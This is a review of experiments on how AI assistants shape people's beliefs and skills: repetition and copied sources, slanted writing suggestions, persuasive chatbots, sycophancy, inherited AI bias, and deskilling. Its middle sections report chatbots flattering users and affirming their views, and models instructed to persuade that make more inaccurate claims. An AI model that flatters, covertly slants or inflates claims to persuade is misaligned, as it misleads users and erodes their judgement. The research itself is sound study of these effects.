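To test this account, Orchinik and colleagues showed nearly 5,000 people 16 news headlines each and asked whether they would like, share or comment on them. Each person saw either 12 true headlines and 4 false ones, or the reverse. Everyone then rated their belief in a mix of old and new headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points, and the effect differed by 1.5 points between the mostly true and mostly false conditions. A later version of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* adds that most people in the mostly false condition showed no effect, and that some believed repeated headlines less.

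Orchinik and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,484 people and statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trust in the speaker predicted the size of the effect better than how familiar, interesting or plausible a statement was. Both results are hard to explain if repetition works on people automatically, whatever the source. But the habit of believing repeated statements more can be sensible on average and still mislead in a particular case. In the laboratory, an experimenter shows the same sentence twice, which is like hearing a recording of the colleague's first report when nobody has checked the gauge again.

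### What a copy is worth

The difference between a new report and a copy can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after someone reports it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But someone who copies the first report would write the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so the probability should stay at 75%.

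Readers often can't tell whether a second report is a copy, and even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of its value as evidence. Suppose an independent writer would make the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, and there is an even chance that the second writer just copied the first. The chance of seeing the second report is then 80% if the claim is true (50% from copying, plus half of 60%) and 60% if it is false (50% plus half of 20%). That ratio of 4 to 3 raises the probability that the claim is true only from 75% to 80%.

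When one model answers the same question again, the new answer is only partly independent of the first. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so a made-up detail may change from one reply to the next, and a detail that stays the same is less likely to be a random slip. But a mistake that the model learned in training may come back every time. If the several-hours rule is such a mistake, the grapefruit man could ask ten times, get the same tip each time and still be wrong.

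Web pages written from a model's output are also copies, though they may not look like it because the model can word each one differently. If the man treated ten such pages as independent reports, he would put the odds at about 59,000 to 1 (3¹⁰). If none of the writers checked the tip, the odds should be only 3 to 1. The pages count for more if some of the writers knew enough pharmacology to leave out a tip that was wrong.

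Mistaking a copy for an independent report could raise belief much more than the illusory truth effect does. Orchinik and colleagues measured a change similar to a move from 50% to 52% belief. A report only 1.08 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would justify that move. Someone who mistakes a copy for an independent report could move from 75% to 90%. So AI-written pages might mislead people more by making it look as if many sources agree than by making a claim feel familiar.

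### Paraphrases and images made with AI

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, measured both belief and apparent agreement. They collected posts from two American disinformation campaigns of 2020, one claiming that the presidential election had been stolen and the other spreading a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. People behind such campaigns often post identical text from many accounts. Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword the posts while keeping their meaning. For example, a warning that a vaccine was "substantially more dangerous than the virus" became "Just a heads up, the vaccine is actually riskier than the virus!"

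In a 2024 experiment, 1,200 people saw sets of posts in which seven out of ten repeated a campaign's message, either word for word or in paraphrase. For comparison, people also saw sets without this repetition. Neither kind of repetition had a statistically significant effect on belief across all participants. Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by an estimated 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with an uncertainty range from −0.02 to 0.29.

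Paraphrases made people think more of the public agreed with the campaign's general story. Identical posts had no detectable effect on this belief, but the difference between the two kinds of post could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI paraphrasing works better than copying. Identical posts made people less willing to share the message, while paraphrases had no detectable effect on sharing.

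Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by about 0.3 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference was only just statistically significant, so the result needs replicating.

This was a hard test for repetition because most participants firmly disbelieved the claims, which were about four years old and politically charged. The usual experiments use trivia that few people have opinions about. Participants also did not rate repeated and new claims side by side, which may have weakened any effect of fluency. Dash and colleagues think longer campaigns, with exposures spread over weeks, could have more influence.

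Earlier research doesn't settle whether paraphrasing a statement raises belief more than repeating it exactly. In the draft figures from Ye and colleagues, the effect is 0.63 standard deviations for paraphrased statements and 0.36 for identical ones, but only 16 of the 366 results involved paraphrases. The 2010 meta-analysis, which had six results for paraphrases, found a smaller effect for paraphrases (0.22) than for exact repetition (0.53).

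Repetition also makes images more credible. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine and AI-generated pictures, then asked them to rate a mixture of these and new ones. People found the pictures they had already seen more credible, whether or not AI had made them. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* reports that the effect was stronger among sceptical participants, who generally gave images low ratings, and suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. Alternatively, their low ratings may have left more room for an increase.

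### Repeated answers from a chatbot

None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot repeats an answer. A search of PubMed, an index of biomedical research that includes much of psychology, found no experiment that did, although one may exist among preprints or in journals that PubMed does not cover.

The existing evidence supports conflicting predictions about how much repetition by AI assistants raises belief. People who judge the truth of a reply as they read it should show little effect of repetition soon afterwards, but this protection seems to fade within days. Repetition also affects belief more when most of what a source says is true. If assistants are mostly right, repetition may therefore raise belief in their occasional errors more than it would for errors from a less reliable source.

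A good test would randomly vary whether a claim appeared in one reply, in several replies, or in a reply and then on web pages based on it. A week or more later, people would rate how true these claims and new ones seemed. Since assistants often argue for what they say, each claim would need to come with the same arguments in every condition, or the test would measure persuasion as well as repetition. Researchers could tell half of the participants that the web pages came from the same model. If that half believed the claims as much as the other half did, labelling AI-written pages would do little to stop people from counting one answer several times.

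## Experiments on slanted answers: how far opinions move and whether the shift lasts

An assistant can change people's opinions with slanted answers, even if it never repeats a claim. These answers can be slanted without being false. For example, an assistant asked about standardised tests could give three true points in their favour and leave out the points against. To measure the effect, researchers have people use an AI set to favour one side, then compare their opinions with those of people who used a neutral AI or none. In most of these experiments, researchers recorded opinions only on the day people used the AI, so the results provide little evidence about whether a shift lasts.

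### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

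With the favourable assistant, people were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of the effect arose because accepting a suggestion saves typing, so the researchers also surveyed people's opinions after the task. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 58th percentile.

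Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues did not survey participants again later. They also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because they worried people would stick to an answer they had already given.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases supporting it. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan (2026) reports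 in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less than those of the people who saw suggestions, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the assistant led people to write slanted views, which then affected what they believed. This doesn't easily account for the people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. Alternatively, people may just pay more attention to a phrase that appears in the middle of their sentence than to a list.

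Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. GPT-4's slanted suggestions again moved people's opinions in the direction of the slant, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Dolan notes that the research covered only short-term effects, so it is unclear how long the half-point shift lasted.

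### Chatbots that take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then proposed another. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved 8% to 9% of the money from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about as much the other way. Some of these changes were not clearly larger than those made by people who talked to the neutral chatbot.

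The other task was about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Opinions mostly moved towards the chatbot's slant. But on the topics that liberals tend to favour, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. A chatbot that is not told to take sides can therefore still shift opinions, and an experiment that uses it as the baseline will miss that shift.

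About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as far as those of the people who didn't. This comparison included fewer than 200 people, so a modest benefit from noticing the bias could have gone undetected. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but they stressed different considerations, such as public safety or equality. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

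*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and included a follow-up. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version moved them by 8.6 points. The two versions were about the same size, so the gain probably came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial learning from text.

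A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained, compared with about 20% of the illusory truth effect in Henderson and colleagues' experiment. The GPT-4o estimate covers only people who answered the second survey, so it would be too high if those who dropped out had kept less of the shift. In the original sessions, fewer than 4% of people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group.

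In Hackenburg and colleagues' British data, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, a difference of about three points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a smaller experiment could easily miss a three-point difference. The two teams' results are closer on tailoring messages to the individual. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, and Hackenburg and colleagues found one of less than half a point.

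### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried eight persuasive strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than this basic instruction.

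The models became less accurate as they included more factual claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers checked the claims using another AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The table compares the average conversation with those in which the model, instructions and training were predicted to be most persuasive. The last two rows are approximate because they come from multiplying averages.

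| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points out of 100) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

People in the most persuasive conversations read about seven times as many inaccurate claims as average, but also about three times as many accurate ones. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded them, because across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict a larger change in opinion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

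A likely explanation is that people responded to the amount of apparent evidence and couldn't check it during a nine-minute chat. Most people can't tell whether the 16th claim about housing policy is less accurate than the 15 before it. A company that trained its assistant only to persuade could therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

The researchers instructed these models to persuade and paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant a quick question about rent control will usually read far fewer claims than the participants did.

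### When the change is towards accuracy

Lasting persuasion can also correct mistakes. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

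This effect lasted better than the political persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that people who learn why a specific piece of evidence is wrong have a fact to remember, whereas people whose views on taxes have moved will keep hearing arguments from the other side. This is a guess, because the two experiments differed in topic, country and measure.

Other ways of reducing conspiracy beliefs have had smaller effects. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz that found a small average effect of 0.16. Checking the specific claims in a theory worked better than teaching general scepticism, and a chatbot can check whichever claims a person brings up. Only a few of the experiments used chatbots, and the vast majority measured beliefs only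 immediately after the intervention.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) applied the same approach to economics in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They selected 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, agreement with the mistaken view had fallen by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Some of this fall might have happened without the chatbot, because the researchers picked people who had just agreed with the view, and people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

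The experiment mainly tested warnings. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the opposing party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. They also wrote more and argued back more.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked, at least partly, while the warnings about writing assistants did not. It gave people a political reason to resist a chatbot they were already arguing with, whereas someone writing an essay with AI suggestions isn't arguing with anyone. But the correction people resisted was one that most economists would endorse. Telling people that a source is against them may protect them from its errors only by making them less willing to learn from it.

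### Chatbots that agree with their users

Some chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, one told to affirm their views or one told to question them, and a fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

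Brief conversations with the affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the questioning ones did the opposite. In the third experiment, which separated praise from facts, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's views, and praise accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. People also saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Someone who is careful only when a chatbot seems biased will therefore tend to be less careful with the affirming chatbots, even though those make views more extreme.

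Sycophancy can mislead people even when everything the chatbot says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by asking people to work out the rule behind some numbers. If the rule is "any three increasing numbers", someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 has given a correct example, but it fits both the guess and the rule, so it can't expose the mistake. A random example such as 3, 7, 20 would show that the guess is wrong. People who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, although examples chosen to fit their guess gave them little reason to be.

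However, sycophantic advice may bring people's decisions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed it less, leaving a gap not detectably different from the one among people who decided alone.

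Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. It probably narrowed because even a flattering chatbot mentions some considerations that the user had overlooked, and because people who expect flattery can discount it. On questions with right answers, people became slightly more accurate. On questions without one, such as how much to share with a stranger, the narrower gap could mean that the chatbot helped people think of things they had missed, or that it just pulled everyone towards the same choice.

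These findings are easier to reconcile when we consider how the chatbots were instructed and what they were compared with. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, only the chatbots with special instructions affected political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments; the ordinary ones had no effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a single sycophantic exchange made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared this with a chatbot told not to be sycophantic, so the result doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

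Findings also differ on how much agreement users want. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study preferred chatbots that affirmed them to ones that challenged them, whereas those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. People may like the amount of agreement ordinary chatbots already give and not want more.

None of these results shows what months of agreement do to beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for three weeks, but studied their relationships rather than their beliefs. By the end, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. That may weaken people's judgement about whom to trust, especially as most of those who preferred the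 sycophantic AI did so because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

### Learning a machine's bias

People may also pick up an AI's bias from verdicts given without arguments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this with pictures of faces. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

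The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers. It exaggerated the small human bias, answering "more sad" for 65% of new sets. This happened because people's answers were inconsistent. If a program can find no pattern in its training answers except that 53% of them are "more sad", it can match 53% of them by saying "more sad" every time. Saying "more sad" at random 53% of the time would match only about 50%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it did say "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

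In the last step, new participants judged 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed. More importantly, their first answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the program's answer for that set. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the program's answers, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the program and 61.4% in the last.

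When people saw other people's answers instead of the program's, their bias did not grow. This was partly because the human answers were less biased. The label also mattered, because the program's answers had less influence when people thought they came from a person. Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but their experiment did not complete the loop. It went from people to a program and then to other people, without training a second program on the new answers. An accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the same kind of learning can also be useful.

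These people's bias grew while the program was still present. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, also tested people after the AI was removed. In three experiments, people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, with or without an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had used the AI made the same errors when they went on to work without it. The bias outlasted the AI's help, but the gap between the two phases of the task was much shorter than the month in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

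A warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that telling people the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. The diagnosis task had clear visual criteria, so anyone who became suspicious could look again and see the right answer. Someone who hears that a writing assistant is biased about the death penalty can't check the answer this way.

### Moved by evidence or moved unawares

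Someone who changes her mind about standardised tests because an AI told her about a sound study has used her own judgement. Her judgement played a smaller part if her view shifted because an AI kept suggesting phrases as she typed, and she would deny that they influenced her. Measuring the size and duration of the shift can't distinguish these cases, because a good argument and an unnoticed nudge could each move her view by half a point for a month.

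Asking people whether the AI influenced them doesn't settle it either. Most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants said the assistant had not changed their argument, but people often forget where they got an idea. Someone may have weighed a suggestion carefully, accepted it for good reasons and later remembered it as her own.

Experiments with opposite slants, such as those by Jakesch and Fisher, can show that a chatbot's slant decided which way opinions moved. If one chatbot moves people left and another moves similar people right, the evidence in the world can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. But each group may have reasoned well from what it saw. Suppose that six out of ten sound studies find that a policy works, and a chatbot mentions only the other four. A reader who concludes that the policy fails has reasoned sensibly from true evidence, but has wrongly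 assumed that it was fairly selected.

The failure of the warnings also has more than one possible explanation. The suggestions may have influenced people unconsciously. Or people may have been convinced by sound arguments, which they had no reason to drop on learning that the source was biased. A better test would be to give people the arguments that the assistant left out. If they then moved back toward their original views, they had been responding to reasons, and the damage could be repaired.

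Researchers can also vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their number and style the same. People who follow evidence should change their opinions more in response to good arguments than bad ones. Jones and colleagues' students did so to some extent, since an adviser arguing for right answers changed more minds than one arguing for wrong answers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' list of arguments tests only how much the writing process adds to the effect of the arguments themselves.

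The experiments on inherited bias contain no arguments. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational for people to learn from an AI they believe is better at the task, and people who glimpse 12 faces for half a second have little other information to use. That defence is much weaker for Vicente and Matute's participants. They could do the task well without help, and the AI's errors were noticeable, yet they went on making the same errors with the evidence in front of them.

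## Tests of how well people think unaided after using AI

Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's errors after it was taken away. Using AI may also make people worse at a task overall, even if the AI makes no errors. To test this, researchers randomly assign some people to use AI for a while, take it away, and compare their performance with that of people who never had it. The comparison group matters because almost anyone does worse after losing a helpful tool, even if their own ability hasn't declined.

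### Not learning, losing a skill and trying less

A low score without AI can have several causes. People who let AI do their practice may never learn the skill. People who already had the skill may lose it through disuse, which researchers call deskilling. Or people may still have the skill but make less effort, perhaps because working alone now feels tedious.

A test at the start helps distinguish missed learning from a drop in performance. Suppose everyone scores 50% at first, and people without AI improve to 70%. If the AI users stay at 50%, they have missed some learning but lost nothing. If they fall to 40%, they have either lost skill or stopped trying. Testing them again the next day, or paying them for right answers, could show which, because effort can return overnight but a lost skill usually takes practice to rebuild.

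The cause also matters for autonomy, because someone who has only lost the habit of making an effort can still check an answer when it is important, while someone who never learned the subject can't.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

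Part of that 17-point gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people from the analysis. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

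The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more (10% compared with 7%), but this difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, 168 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. After losing GPT-5, people answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while those who had never had it answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

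Skipping explains only part of these losses. On the problems they attempted, participants who had been given access to GPT-5 were right about 71%, 79% and 83% of the time in the three experiments, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the others. This gap could still reflect lower effort, because people can try less hard without pressing "skip", and participants earned the same however many problems they solved.

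The loss seems to have occurred mainly among people who asked GPT-5 for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. If the whole six-point gap between the groups came from those who mostly asked for answers, they lost about ten points on average (6 ÷ 0.61).

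However, people chose how to use GPT-5. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. AI use can't explain that difference, so these people were probably more capable or motivated than average. The same could be true of people who asked for hints.

People without AI also got more practice, because they worked out every problem themselves and saw the solution after each mistake. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 made some people worse or practice made the others better. Another group that spent the same time on something unrelated would help separate these effects.

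Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately after taking away their access to GPT-5, and note that nobody knows whether the effect would last for hours or days.

### A school mathematics trial

Teenagers preparing for school exams have more reason to learn than people paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI help on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students began each session by practising material they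 had already covered in class.

Some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window or GPT Tutor, a version instructed to guide students without giving away the answer, which was meant to protect learning. The students then worked without AI.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chat and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with books alone. These are relative gains, so if students with only books had averaged 30 out of 100, the others would have averaged about 44 and 68. When students later worked without AI, those who had used the plain chat got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but Bastani and colleagues do not report in their abstract that its users did better than students who had never had AI.

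A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both versions were working well. Bastani and colleagues found that students used the plain chat as a "crutch", which suggests they missed the learning that practice normally brings. Students did the unaided work in the same session as the practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasted until the end of term.

### The essay study with brain recordings

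In the best-known study of unaided thinking after AI use, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) followed 54 people, most of them students at universities around Boston, over four months. Each person wrote three 20-minute essays on questions such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 could search the web but not use AI, and 18 had no tools. Everyone wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which recorded electrical activity in the brain.

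The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was linked. It was generally strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. But the ChatGPT group was recorded while using it, so the difference may reflect people doing less mental work when a program writes some of the text, rather than losing the ability to do it.

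After each essay, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from it. The table shows how many of the 18 in each group did so correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 16 |

News reports often mention that no ChatGPT user could quote their essay correctly the first time they were asked, but most could once they knew the question was coming. They had probably paid little attention to the wording at first. ChatGPT had also written some of it, and other people's wording is harder to remember than one's own.

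Only the fourth session tested unaided writing after AI use. Eighteen people returned and wrote again on a topic they had chosen before. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the group without tools had reached in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues describe this as a sign of "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens people's thinking later.

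However, the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than the group without tools had in its first session. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because both groups were writing their first essay of the study without tools, and it shows no loss. It is still imperfect, because the former ChatGPT users were returning to a familiar topic. Human teachers and an AI judge both gave their unaided essays high marks.

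The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many people could quote their essays correctly in the fourth session. In the results section, seven of the nine people who had stopped using ChatGPT quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine who had just started using it. The discussion section reverses these figures. The reversed figures would be evidence of a large effect, whereas those in the results section give no sign of lasting harm.

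Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out this contradiction and several other problems in *Comment on*, a published critique of the study. They calculate that such a study would need about 159 participants, although they assume a stricter standard than researchers usually require. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the study's paper doesn't clearly explain how it allowed for the false alarms that so many tests produce. The fourth session also had no group that used the same tool again on a familiar topic. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists also warn against reading too much into such a small experiment.

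### Doctors who had grown used to AI

Experienced doctors offer a better test of deskilling than students do, because they already have a skill to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In these examinations, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and finding more of them prevents more cancers.

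In late 2021, the doctors' four clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

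This study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in total. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, or of why over a third of the patients were examined.

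The results with AI switched on suggest that something else may also have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either the patients had changed or doctors had become less careful even with AI. In either case, a decline that appears only when the AI is off can't fully explain the results.

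Detection rates fell most, by about 8 and 12 points, at the two clinics where they had been highest before AI, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Unusually good results often return to normal (regression to the mean). This could explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains less well why they fell at all four. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

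Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating". Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the result. A review of AI and doctors' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skills after using AI.

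A larger study in Norway has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
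|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before it. The 31% drop in the odds in Poland is outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve after AI, but almost entirely because the three with the lowest detection rates before AI did very few examinations afterwards. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study had a comparison group without AI.

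Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, they may recover once the help is permanently gone. The Polish result, if AI caused it, would then be a temporary change in attention.

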